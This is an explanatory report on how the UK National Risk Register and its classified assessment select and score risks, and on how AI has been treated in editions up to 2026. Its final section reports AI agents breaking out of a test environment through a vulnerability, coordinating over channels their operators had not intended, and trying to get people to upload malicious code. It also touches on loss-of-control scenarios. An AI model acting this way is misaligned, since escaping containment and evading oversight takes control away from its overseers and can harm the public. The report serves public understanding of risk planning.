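# The UK National Security Risk Assessment and National Risk Register: how risks are scored, and how artificial intelligence has been treated

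## What the assessment and the register are, and how a risk gets in

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the British government's internal, classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the United Kingdom, such as floods, pandemics, power failures, terrorist attacks and wars abroad. The National Risk Register (NRR) is the published version, in which officials remove the most sensitive material or merge it into broader groups. The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government, runs both. For each risk, officials describe a bad but plausible scenario, estimate its likelihood and the harm it would do, and plot it on a grid called the risk matrix so that planners can compare risks. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. It contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according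 to its companion booklet, the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

Government departments and local resilience forums work from the NSRA. The forums are regional partnerships in which emergency services, councils and health bodies plan together, and England has 38 of them. Each forum writes a community risk register for its own area, so Lincolnshire's register gives weight to North Sea surges and Greater London's to the safety of high-rise housing. The NRR is for people outside these bodies who also have to plan: the operators of power, water and transport networks, other businesses, charities, and academics who might challenge the assessments. The government does not aim it at the general public, for whom it publishes separate advice.

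Both documents are meant to help people prepare for consequences that many emergencies share. Hospitals need room for many injured people whether the cause is a flood, a bomb or a factory explosion. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) gives a worked example with made-up numbers. Suppose the scenarios involve 200 casualties for an industrial accident, 400 for a terrorist attack, 50 for public disorder and 1,000 for flooding. Officials take the largest figure, the one for flooding, and set a "planning assumption" of 1,000 casualties. A service that can cope with that many can also cope with the other three events, and has some protection against an event that nobody foresaw. The most worrying risks get specific plans on top of these general capabilities. In their foreword to the 2019 assessment, the deputy national security adviser and the government's chief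 scientific adviser asked readers to concentrate on the planning that follows from the risks rather than on where each one falls on the matrix.

The government has made classified risk assessments since 2005 and published the first register in 2008, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Resilience Lessons Digest* (2023). For some years there were two classified assessments. The National Risk Assessment covered domestic emergencies over five years, while the original NSRA, which the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2* presents as an extension of it, covered twenty years and included events overseas. The Cabinet Office merged them in 2019. Six more registers had appeared by 2020, but the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023), published that August, was the first to follow the structure, content and method of the NSRA. Officials used to redo the classified assessment about every two years,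 but in January 2025 the government announced in its *National Risk Register* (2025) that the NSRA had become a "dynamic" assessment, in which officials can revise a risk as often as the evidence requires. The 2025 edition lists only eleven altered entries and no new risks, and the total stayed at 89. The 2026 edition made more changes, including adding at least seven new risks.

### From proposal to entry

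The government publishes the outline of its method but not all of the detail. The registers contain the list of risks (some of them grouped), the scales for likelihood and impact, the definition of the scenarios and the tasks of the expert reviewers. The UK Government's 2023 register describes the threshold for including a risk only as "a substantial impact" on safety, security or critical systems at a national level. Outsiders know the actual tests because the Covid-19 Inquiry, the public inquiry into the handling of the pandemic, released papers on the 2019 method and selected, partly blacked-out pages of the 2019 assessment. The tests below are those of 2019, and some may have changed, because the government reworked the method for the 2022 assessment and announced another review in 2025.

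Government departments and agencies propose risks for the NSRA. Each keeps a register of what could go wrong in its own field, and only the most serious entries are candidates. To propose a new risk, or a large change to an existing one, the department writes a rationale and cites the original evidence. That evidence might be a lesson from an emergency or exercise in Britain or elsewhere, new research, or a change in the country's exposure, such as an attacker acquiring a new capability. The UK Government's guide links several of the 2026 additions to specific developments. It traces the new risk of "digital resilience failure" to the global IT outage of July 2024, and a new risk of cyber attack on water infrastructure to reported attacks on the water sector. For others, such as serious disruption to the criminal justice system, it mentions no single event.

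In 2019 proposals went to the Risk Assessment Steering Group, a cross-government body chaired by the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit then in charge of the NSRA. Its members considered whether the scenario had consequences that no other risk in the assessment captured, and whether it was much more likely than existing risks with similar consequences. They also considered where it would probably fall on the matrix and how adding it would affect contingency planning.

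Four broad tests guided the selection. First, a risk had to be either a civil emergency as defined by the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (roughly, an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or the country's security) or another serious threat to national security. Second, it had to be plausible, which generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event in the next year. An attack could instead meet this test if there was credible evidence that a potential perpetrator had the intent and the capability, and that the country was vulnerable to the attack described. Third, the harm had to be considerable and the response a major challenge, so a scenario that scored zero in several categories of impact was unlikely to qualify. Fourth, the scenario had to represent a type of risk, because the Cabinet Office wanted to avoid several entries with nearly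 the same consequences.

The 2019 paper wrongly converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. The correct figure is 0.001%. Even this threshold is very low, since the lowest band on the likelihood scale covers everything under 0.2%. The test therefore excludes few risks whose likelihood can be estimated. Estimating the likelihood is harder than meeting the threshold, at least for accidents and natural hazards, where there is no attacker whose intent and capability could be assessed instead.

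Risks that fell short went "under review", to be looked at again later. The grounds for leaving a risk there were:

- its impact would not be enough to challenge central government;
- officials put the likelihood of the scenario within one or two years at under 1 in 100,000;
- its impact was similar to that of another, more likely risk;
- its description was so specific that officials could not carry out parts of the assessment;
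- there was not enough evidence to assess it.

Delaying a risk because a similar one is more likely does little harm, since the more likely one already shapes the planning assumptions. Delaying a risk for lack of evidence can do more harm, because its consequences may not be covered by anything else on the list. The label also applied to risks already in the assessment that their owners were reworking. Most of the 2019 list of risks under review is blacked out, but one entry is legible. The environment department, Defra, was still developing a scenario for a new animal disease that can pass to humans and is spread by insects or similar carriers, and the Cabinet Office left it out of that year's assessment.

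Since the 2022 assessment, a risk must also be acute to be included. An acute risk is a discrete event that may need an emergency response, such as a flood, a major fire or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a continuing challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The UK Government's 2026 guide gives climate change, the evolving impact of artificial intelligence and antimicrobial resistance as examples. Chronic risks usually unfold over a longer time, but the government's response is a more useful way to tell the two apart, since it changes policy to deal with a chronic risk and mounts an emergency operation for an acute one. The two kinds of risk also interact. For example, if antibiotics stop working, a pandemic kills more people through secondary infections.

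In 2019 the NSRA still included both acute and chronic risks, and departments had to describe a chronic risk such as modern slavery as an increase over a set period so that it resembled an event. Chronic risks now have their own publication, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 of them. However, at every update of the NSRA, departments must still show how chronic risks feed into the acute events they assess.

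### The reasonable worst-case scenario

Once a risk is included, one department or agency becomes its owner. The owner writes the reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk once highly unlikely variations are discounted, and later supplies the scores. The scenario must be based on intelligence reports, reliable data or historical precedent. According to the 2019 method, every owner is asked for the same sort of scenario so that the risks can be compared. If one department described a mild flood and another a catastrophic cyber attack, their positions on the matrix would reflect the departments' pessimism more than the risks themselves.

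In the 2026 edition, for example, the pandemic scenario is a disease from an as yet unknown pathogen ("disease X") that makes up to half the population ill and greatly increases demand on health and social care services for several years. The government rates the impact as catastrophic and the likelihood at 5–25%. Half is a planning figure rather than a forecast, and the UK Government's guide says the share could be higher or lower, depending on the pathogen. The scenario is severe enough to test hospitals and employers, but less extreme than the worst disease imaginable. For river flooding, planners similarly assume a two-week event in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks.

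A risk's likelihood is the chance that its scenario will occur at the stated scale within the assessment period (five years for accidents and natural hazards, two for deliberate attacks), not the chance that, for example, a pandemic of any size will occur. A scenario can therefore have a low likelihood score even when some event of the same general kind is likely. The Cabinet Office made a related point about animal disease in 2019, saying that an outbreak of foot and mouth on the scale of the scenario might be unlikely, but the chance that one of the many other exotic diseases would arrive was much higher.

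The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of an outside review of the 2019 method that the Cabinet Office requested, stresses that such scenarios are not predictions and often carry significant uncertainty. Planners are also supposed to consider variations. Since the 2022 assessment, risk owners have added further scenarios where the impacts or the planning would differ substantially, which is why coastal, river and surface water flooding have separate entries. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry nevertheless wants the government to move away from relying on single scenarios.

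### Expert challenge

When writing scenarios under the 2019 method, owners could consult their department's chief scientific adviser, other departments, the intelligence agencies, industry (especially the companies that run critical infrastructure) and outside academics. Risks that affected many departments also went to expert review groups coordinated by the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. Some groups covered a type of threat, such as cyber attacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others covered a type of harm, such as damage to human welfare, essential services or the economy.

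The UK Government's 2023 register lists the experts' tasks. They may supplement, clarify or refine the information a risk's owner submits, and point out where it is uncertain. They help resolve inconsistencies in how impact is scored, help owners describe impact better, and identify long-term trends that bear on the risk. All of these tasks begin with a risk that a department has already put forward. Officials also consult outside specialists when they identify risks, so an expert could say that one was missing, but the list gives experts no power to add a risk or overrule an owner's score.

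After the Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the country's preparedness, the government made this challenge more formal. The UK Government (2025) reported in July that the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science had set up an Expert Advisory Programme to question the assumptions behind the assessments more explicitly. Five groups were already meeting, and the government expected three more to be ready by early 2026. In the first round, the experts commented on human welfare, behavioural science, security and essential services. Specialists in economics and the needs of vulnerable people were to join for the cycle that began in June 2025. The risk's owner is still responsible for the figures and has to turn the agreed scenario into one score for likelihood and another for impact.

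## How likelihood and impact are scored

Both scores run from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Each likelihood score stands for a range of percentages. The impact score combines dozens of separate estimates of harm, and the government has published much less about how it does this than about how it scores likelihood.

### Likelihood

The boundaries between the five bands are 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, each five times the one before. A risk that scores 3 is therefore roughly five times as likely as one that scores 2, although two risks on either side of a boundary, such as 0.9% and 1.1%, may hardly differ. The top band starts as low as 25% because, as the UK Government's 2023 register explains, all the risks in the NSRA are relatively unlikely events.

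For accidents and natural hazards, officials estimate the percentage mostly from records of past events, models and expert analysis. For deliberate attacks, they assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of the likely targets, then combine the three into one percentage using the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) yardstick, the intelligence community's standard scale for linking words to percentage ranges. In the register's version, "remote chance" means 0–5%, "highly unlikely" 5–25%, "unlikely" 25–35%, and so on up to "almost certain" at 95–100%.

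The yardstick's terms do not match the five bands well. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 all fall within "remote chance", while the five terms from "unlikely" to "almost certain" all score 5. Only "highly unlikely" has a score to itself, 4. An analyst who calls an attack a "remote chance" therefore has to make a finer estimate before anyone can score it, and the registers do not explain how intent, capability and vulnerability determine that estimate.

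In its 2019 assessment, the Cabinet Office warned that malicious risks tended to sit towards the right-hand, more likely side of the matrix because of how intelligence analysts assess them. It was generally less confident in those scores than in the scores for hazards with a long and reliable record.

### Two years or five

The 2019 assessment looked two years ahead. Since the 2022 assessment, officials have scored non-malicious risks over five years, on the grounds that they can assess these confidently over that period. They still score malicious risks over two years because, according to the UK Government's 2026 guide, these threats can change much more quickly.

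This means that the same score implies a different annual chance for an attack than for a flood. If an event has a constant annual chance *q*, its chance of occurring at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*. Working backwards from the published bands gives these annual figures:

| Score | Chance within the assessment period | Annual chance, non-malicious (five years) | Annual chance, malicious (two years) |
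|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | below 0.04% | below 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | above 25% | above 5.6% | above 13.4% |

A flood and a cyber attack that both score 4 are in the same column of the matrix, but the attack may be more than twice as likely in any given year. An attack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3, but its chance over five years would be 9.7%, which would score 4. Any attack with a two-year chance between about 2% and 5%, which is most of the band for a score of 3, would also move up to 4 if it were scored over five years.

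The conversions assume a constant rate, which is reasonable for earthquakes but less so for terrorists or hostile states, whose plans can change within months. The exact figures for attacks are therefore only illustrative. Even without that assumption, an attack is at least as likely to occur within five years as within the first two. Readers therefore have to adjust for the different periods before comparing an attack with an accident, although the 2023 register says that using one scale for both kinds of risk allows "like-for-like comparison".

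The change also makes it harder to compare assessments from before and after 2022. A hazard with a 3% chance over two years has a 7.3% chance over five, so its likelihood score on the present bands would rise from 3 to 4 even though it was no more dangerous. Similarly, when the Cabinet Office merged its two assessments in 2019, it told readers that pandemic influenza, storms, heavy snow and animal disease had moved on the matrix because of the new method.

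### Impact

Officials assess the harm from each scenario under seven headings, which the government calls dimensions:

- human welfare, which covers deaths, injuries, physical and mental illness, evacuation and the need for shelter;
- behaviour, meaning public outrage and changes in what people do;
- essential services, from transport, health care and schools to food, water, energy, finance and telecommunications;
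- the economy, including lost working hours;
- the environment;
- security, including the effects on the police, the armed forces, the borders and the criminal justice system;
- international order, which includes Britain's relations with other countries, breaches of international law and the displacement of people.

Most dimensions contain several indicators. Under the 2019 method, the risk's owner filled in a spreadsheet, and each indicator received a score from 0 to 5 for the scope, scale and duration of the harm. The maximum totals in the 2019 assessment imply that it used 49 indicators. Essential services had 25, human welfare had nine, and the economy and the environment had one each. After Covid-19, the government added an indicator for its own ability to deliver services and revised others, such as the one for disruption to education.

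Officials look mainly at harm within the United Kingdom, even when the event happens abroad. They also gather information on whether a scenario would harm vulnerable groups especially badly, but record this in words alongside the scores.

The registers of 2023 and 2025 give the bands for three indicators as examples:

| Score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
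| 2 | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5 | more than 1,000 | more than 2,000 | tens of billions |

(The small overlaps in the casualty bands are in the original.) Each step up means about five times as many deaths or casualties but ten times the cost.

The top bands for deaths and casualties have no upper limit. An event that kills 1,001 people and one that kills 500,000 both score 5 for deaths. If the scale continued upwards, with each threshold five times the last, 500,000 deaths would score 8. The 2019 planning assumption for an influenza pandemic was 820,000 deaths, hundreds of times the threshold for a 5. A vaccine programme that cut the toll of such a pandemic from 500,000 to 5,000 would save 495,000 lives but leave the score for deaths unchanged. Planners can still see the difference in the scenario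 and the planning assumptions.

### How the impact scores become one

The 2023 and 2025 registers state only that officials combine the scores for the dimensions into an overall score, and do not give the exact rule. The 2026 guide describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions, which sounds closer to taking the highest score than an average. According to the UK government's 2019 method paper, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat used an "impact assessment tool" to convert the departments' answers into a score, but the pages released by the Covid-19 Inquiry do not include the formula.

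Two of the released risk summaries rule out the simplest formulas, at least for 2019. Each gives the total of the indicator scores, out of a possible 245, and the overall impact score. Pandemic influenza had a total of 113 and an overall score of 5. "Emerging infectious disease", a smaller outbreak like SARS or MERS, had a total of 40 and an overall score of 3. Officials cannot have taken a plain average of the indicators, since that would give about 2.3 for influenza and 0.8 for the emerging disease. They did not take the highest score either, because the emerging disease scored 4 for economic cost but only 3 overall. Nor did they average the highest score in each dimension, because influenza scored zero for the environment, so its average could not have exceeded 4.3.

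A formula that weighted severe harms much more than mild ones could fit both cases and the wording of the 2026 guide, but this is a guess. Without the actual formula, outsiders can challenge the published scenario or the overall score, but they cannot check how the score was derived from the scenario.

The *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), is more open on this point. It covers 22 health risks with a method similar to the NRR's, and uses the same scenarios where the two overlap. UKHSA averages its component scores, which can hide one catastrophic effect among several minor ones. Its bands for deaths are also higher, with the top one starting at 5,001, so 3,000 deaths score 4 in the HSRA and 5 in the NRR. UKHSA acknowledges that the same scenario can therefore receive slightly different impact scores in the two documents.

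### The risk matrix

The matrix has likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the quantity. An ordinary scale from 0 to 25% would squeeze the three lowest likelihood bands into the first fifth of the axis. The logarithmic scale makes rare events easier to tell apart, but it also makes large differences look small. Two risks one square apart may differ fivefold in likelihood, and two in the top row may differ by far more than that in the number of deaths.

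In 2019 officials also coloured the matrix to help decide which risks needed specific plans on top of the general preparations. Red risks probably needed them, risks with a limited or moderate impact did not, and officials decided case by case for unlikely risks with a significant impact.

Each score comes with a confidence rating, which depends on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside factors, such as world events, that might change the result. On the chart for an individual risk, lines extending from the dot show the uncertainty. The registers do not explain how officials set the length of these lines. UKHSA explains the method for its own charts, on which an arrow crosses no bands for high confidence, one for moderate and two for low.

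The lines can be long. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that for a digital outage in the 2026 edition, the range runs from 1% to more than 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact. That range covers nine of the 25 squares. The combined matrix, where most readers will compare the risks, shows "digital resilience failure" only as a number in one square, at 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact, so it looks the same there as a risk that officials understand well.

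### What averaging hides

The government merges some sensitive risks into groups for publication, to avoid helping an attacker or exposing a company. The risks in each group have similar exposure and need similar capabilities. Each group's position on the matrix is the average of its members' likelihood and impact scores.

An average can describe an event that is not in the group. Suppose a group contains two attacks, one fairly likely but with little damage (likelihood 5, impact 1) and the other very unlikely but catastrophic (likelihood 1, impact 5). Their average is 3 for both likelihood and impact, which a reader would take to mean a moderate event with a 1–5% chance. Someone who planned for that event would be preparing for neither attack, including the catastrophic one.

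Averages also make changes hard to interpret. In the 2025 register, the likelihood score for conventional (non-cyber) attacks on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3. The register says that this score is an average of several scenarios, but not which of them changed. A small revision to one scenario could cause such a drop. For example, if a group had four scenarios with likelihood scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3, the average would be 3.5, which rounds to 4. Lowering one score by one point would reduce the average to 3.25, which rounds to 3, and move the whole group one column to the left.

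The government can also withdraw a score. The 2023 edition placed a malicious drone incident on the matrix with a moderate impact. The 2025 edition kept the entry but removed its score.

### Water supply, from minor to catastrophic

The entry for "water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water" shows how much a score can change. The 2023 and 2025 matrices put it in the bottom row, for minor impacts, alongside an earthquake and an outbreak of the plant disease *Xylella fastidiosa*. The 2026 matrix rates its impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25%, which puts it in the same square as a pandemic. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), by the BCI, a professional body for business continuity planners, describes these two as the most severe risks in the new edition.

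The earlier scenario was already serious. The Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, the online entry for the 2023 edition, describes the failure of one or more treatment works in a single region. Piped water would suddenly stop or become unsafe to drink even after boiling, which would affect schools, hospitals and prisons. The scenario also relies on water companies to bring in supplies by tanker, help one another and provide an alternative supply as soon as possible, and within 24 hours at the latest. Confidence in these measures may explain the low score, although the Cabinet Office does not say so.

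The 2026 guide attributes the change to "further analysis", which found much more significant effects on essential services than officials had previously expected. It does not cite any new event or worsening in the condition of the pipes. Its assessment of the response is also bleaker. It warns that the usual arrangements might be overwhelmed if an outage affected hundreds of thousands of customers or lasted for weeks or months, and that the authorities might then consider evacuating people to areas with water. It is unclear whether officials enlarged the scenario or only reassessed its consequences.

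This correction was four points, the largest possible on a scale of 1 to 5, whereas the three score changes listed in the 2025 edition were one point each. Even the arrow that UKHSA uses for low confidence crosses only two bands, so an uncertainty range drawn that way would not have reached the new score. Treatment works are also familiar infrastructure, with known owners and many past failures to study. If officials could underestimate the effects of losing them by this much, low scores for less familiar risks deserve some caution.

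### Risks that occur together

The 2019 assessment scored only single events, not combinations of them, though its method paper named two ways events can combine. Linked risks happen at or near the same time because they share a cause or because one causes the other, as when a severe storm leads to river flooding. Compound risks have separate causes, but one makes the other much worse, as heavy snow would during a fuel shortage. The owner of each risk listed both kinds on its summary page.

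The page for pandemic influenza, for example, lists antimicrobial resistance, heavy snow, animal disease and a failure of the national electricity network. It adds that a pandemic would probably worsen the great majority of the other risks in the assessment, because every sector would be short of staff. This substantially qualifies the other scores, which describe the effects of each event on a country that is otherwise coping.

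The Cabinet Office's 2023 lessons digest uses the term "cascading risk" for one failure that sets off a series of others. In its example, severe weather causes a flood, which damages electricity equipment, cuts the power and then disrupts communications. Scenarios can include some of these effects, as the river flooding scenario does with its loss of electricity and telecommunications. Two unrelated emergencies that happen at the same time are harder to include, because neither risk's owner is naturally responsible for the combination.

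The eight "linked scenarios" in the 2026 edition appear to be variants of individual risks rather than combinations of different ones. The term seems to refer to the extra lettered entries on the matrix, of which there are also eight. For example, coastal, river and surface water flooding are listed as 53a, 53b and 53c. UKHSA has scored one true combination, a winter in which influenza, norovirus and other seasonal illnesses occur together.

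Scoring risks one at a time can also make the overall risk seem lower than it is. Ten independent risks that each have a 10% chance of happening over five years would all be in the 5–25% column, but the chance that at least one of them happens in that time is 65%.

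## How the editions since 2023 have treated artificial intelligence

Officials left chronic risks out of the NSRA they completed in autumn 2022, and the public register of August 2023 left them out too. It dropped the entries that earlier registers had included for climate change, antimicrobial resistance and serious and organised crime. The UK Government explained that emergency planners would find a list of discrete events easier to use. Policy teams would continue to deal with chronic risks, and the government was setting up a separate process to assess them.

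This decision has shaped how later editions treat artificial intelligence (AI). The 2023 register discusses AI in its method chapter, in a passage on chronic risks, and gives it no scenario, score or place on the matrix. The government described AI as a risk it was still examining, with implications for both chronic and acute risks. It named two possible harms, an increase in harmful misinformation and disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled the technology badly. Handling it badly could presumably mean adopting it too slowly as well as too carelessly. The passage does not mention cyber attacks or AI systems acting on their own.

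Most of the accompanying text is about policy. It covers the planned summit on AI safety, a taskforce on foundation models (large general-purpose AI systems) and a white paper from earlier in 2023, in which ministers promised a central function to identify and monitor risks from AI.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) kept the same arrangement. None of its 89 risks was an AI scenario, although AI could play a part in several of them, such as cyber attacks on hospitals or telecommunications. Officials had updated the scenarios for attacks on health care and transport since 2023, but the table of changes gives no reasons, so it is unclear whether AI was a factor. The separate process for chronic risks was now in place, and the government's list of 26 drivers of chronic risk included AI. The analysis behind the list was still classified, so readers could see that the government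 regarded AI as a long-term problem, but not what it expected to happen.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The government published the analysis in July 2025. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science had developed a new method for it because, the government said, the nature of chronic risks makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective". The government does not explain why, but the reason is presumably that a percentage chance over five years needs an event that either happens or does not, such as a flood. A gradual loss of jobs to automation has no date on which it occurs.

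Officials first reviewed the literature on each risk, and experts inside and outside government challenged the findings. They then considered how the risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or, where they had none, ideas from workshops. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. Each assessment therefore contains a summary of the present position, some possible futures and a diagram of these connections.

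There are no likelihood or impact scores and no reasonable worst-case scenarios. A reader cannot tell from the document whether the government considers AI a greater danger than plant pests, which also get four pages. (The list has 26 risks but only 25 have chapters, because the analysis of end-to-end encryption was still under review.)

The government also suggests an exercise for organisations that want to use the analysis. Staff choose several chronic risks, perhaps at random, write short scenarios in which the risks combine, and follow the consequences from one year ahead to twenty years or more. In the government's example, advances in AI-designed ransomware make cyber attacks more frequent and severe. Firms try to hire more defenders, but too few people have the skills, so many firms remain exposed. The exercise gives planners a scenario and a list of actions to take, but not a planning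 assumption, such as the number of casualties a hospital should be able to treat.

The chapter on AI concentrates on frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks. It covers harms from faults in the systems, such as unfair decisions caused by biased training data. Attackers can insert harmful data during training to distort a system's output. People can also misuse AI for disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks or the production of child sexual abuse material. Even systems that work as intended could put people out of work, reduce income tax receipts, widen global inequality and use more energy.

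The chapter divides the future into "short-term trajectories" and "longer-term uncertainties" but gives no dates for either. The government thought that, in the short term, AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media, and easier access to models could help less sophisticated attackers. For the longer term, it was unsure how many jobs AI would displace or create, and it thought an AI arms race might make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse.

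Neither list includes loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and cannot readily be brought back under it. The chapter's closest reference to it is a general remark that advances in AI may outpace safety measures.

The diagram links AI to five other chronic risks, including fraud and the dominance of a few technology companies, and to two acute risks, both deliberate attacks. The acute risks are cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, where the concern is that someone might use frontier AI to design a bioweapon. The diagram does not link AI to any accident, such as a technological failure at a bank. It also does not show how strong each link is, so the owner of the biological attack risk could not use it to work out how far to raise a likelihood score.

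The government lists three mitigations: a research laboratory for AI security, an NHS programme on AI in health care, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests advanced models. All three involve research, testing or collaboration, as one would expect for a chronic risk, and none is an emergency plan. The government says the mitigations throughout the analysis are examples and may not represent current policy.

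Unlike the dynamic NSRA, the Chronic Risks Analysis is a snapshot. Ministers plan to publish a new one before the end of the current Parliament.

### AI in the 2026 register

AI was more prominent when the government published the next register in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's press release, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), links the addition of several cyber risks to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. In its guide to the register, the government explains that AI can automate the launch of cyber attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lets less skilled people carry them out.

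The guide also discusses AI alongside a broader concern, the country's reliance on vulnerable digital systems. Three new risks reflect this: digital resilience failure, a cyber attack on data infrastructure, and disruption of data infrastructure by other means. AI only partly explains them. For example, a faulty software update caused the global IT outage behind the first.

The two documents do not name the same additions:

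| New risk | Press release | Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Interference in democracy | yes | yes |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | yes | yes |
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | yes | yes |
| Digital resilience failure | yes | yes |
| Disruption of data infrastructure | no | yes |
| Disruption of the criminal justice system | no | yes |
| Accidental damage to the gas transmission network | no | yes |
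| Cyber attack on police systems | yes | no |

The press release gives a total of seven new risks and names five of them. The guide names seven, but the two lists together contain eight different risks. Seven fits the published totals, since the 2025 edition had 89 risks, the government removed one (disruption of Russian gas supplies), and the 2026 edition has 95. Most likely, the attack on police systems and the disruption of the criminal justice system are one entry under two names. Otherwise, the government must have added eight risks and removed or merged a second one without announcing it.

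None of the eight is an AI scenario. The 2025 edition did not have one either, and the guide still classes AI as a chronic risk. The 2026 register therefore almost certainly has no standalone entry for AI.

AI can still affect the scores of other risks, because risk owners must show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to acute ones. For instance, the owner of the new risk of a cyber attack on water infrastructure would have to consider whether AI makes such an attack more likely or more damaging. The government does not publish the risk owners' evidence in its guide, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI has added to any particular score.

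It is hard to tell from the matrix whether AI has changed the risk of cyber attacks. The combined entry for cyber attacks was in the same square in 2026 as in 2023, with a moderate impact and a likelihood of 5–25% over two years. AI could still have made a difference, because the likelihood could have risen from 6% to 24% without leaving the band. The entry is also an average across a group of risks, and that group may now include some of the new cyber risks.

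In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, warned that AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure would come within two years. According to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, underinvestment in technology has left British organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit long-standing weaknesses. Malicious risks are also assessed over two years, so the warning is directly relevant to their current scores. However, an attack could occur in that period and still be much less severe than the reasonable worst-case scenario, so the warning alone does not justify the top likelihood score of 5.

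### A separate register for AI risks

In February 2026, five months before the new edition, the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government keeps all risks in the register under review, that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covers it. He did not say whether the next register would include the scenarios.

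Jarvis then pointed to another document, an AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios. The register may have developed from the central risk function that ministers promised in 2023, although Jarvis did not mention a connection.

The answer shows that at least one department, DSIT, considered loss of control plausible enough to write scenarios about it. It does not show how likely or harmful DSIT judged these scenarios to be, or whether DSIT scored them on the NSRA's scales. Local resilience forums plan from the NSRA, so a scenario that exists only in DSIT's register would not affect their preparations unless officials passed it on in some other way.

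A second question, put to DSIT on the same day, was whether current risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate. In *Artificial Intelligence*, DSIT minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) described the work of AISI, including its role in making the evaluation of AI risks more rigorous, but did not say whether the modelling was adequate.

It is also unclear who keeps the AI risk register now. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), an October 2026 speech setting out the government's approach, listed the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade as its publishers, but not DSIT.

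### Preparing for incidents with AI agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reported incidents involving AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks with little or no supervision. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, described the incidents to Parliament on 7 September. One agent had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In one case, hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days through channels their operators had not intended. Some agents had also tried to get people to do things for them, such as uploading malicious code to the internet.

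All the incidents began in testing or development environments, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. Narayan said that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. However, the affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards that applied to them, so those standards were evidently not enough. The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build the capability to respond to incidents with AI agents, but Narayan did not say how it would divide the money.

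On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced that officials were working with the NCSC and AISI on plans for how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Officials would need to establish quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says existing arrangements may not be enough, because a major incident with AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are set up to handle. Narayan described the work as "first steps".

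Ministers also said they were considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to cover loss of control as well as AI-enabled cyber attacks. One idea was a way to identify and report near misses. Such reports could eventually help with scoring, since officials rely partly on data to estimate the likelihood of accidents. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment intended to help it learn how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government left further measures to secondary legislation and consultation with industry.

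Officials also used AI for defence, to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in government software in two pilot programmes across 18 departments. Narayan announced an urgent extension of this work.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November, telling a committee of MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI and ordered an urgent investigation into a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing. The register could already cover an attack of this kind, for instance under its cyber risks, but it has no known entry for an AI system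 that escapes human control.

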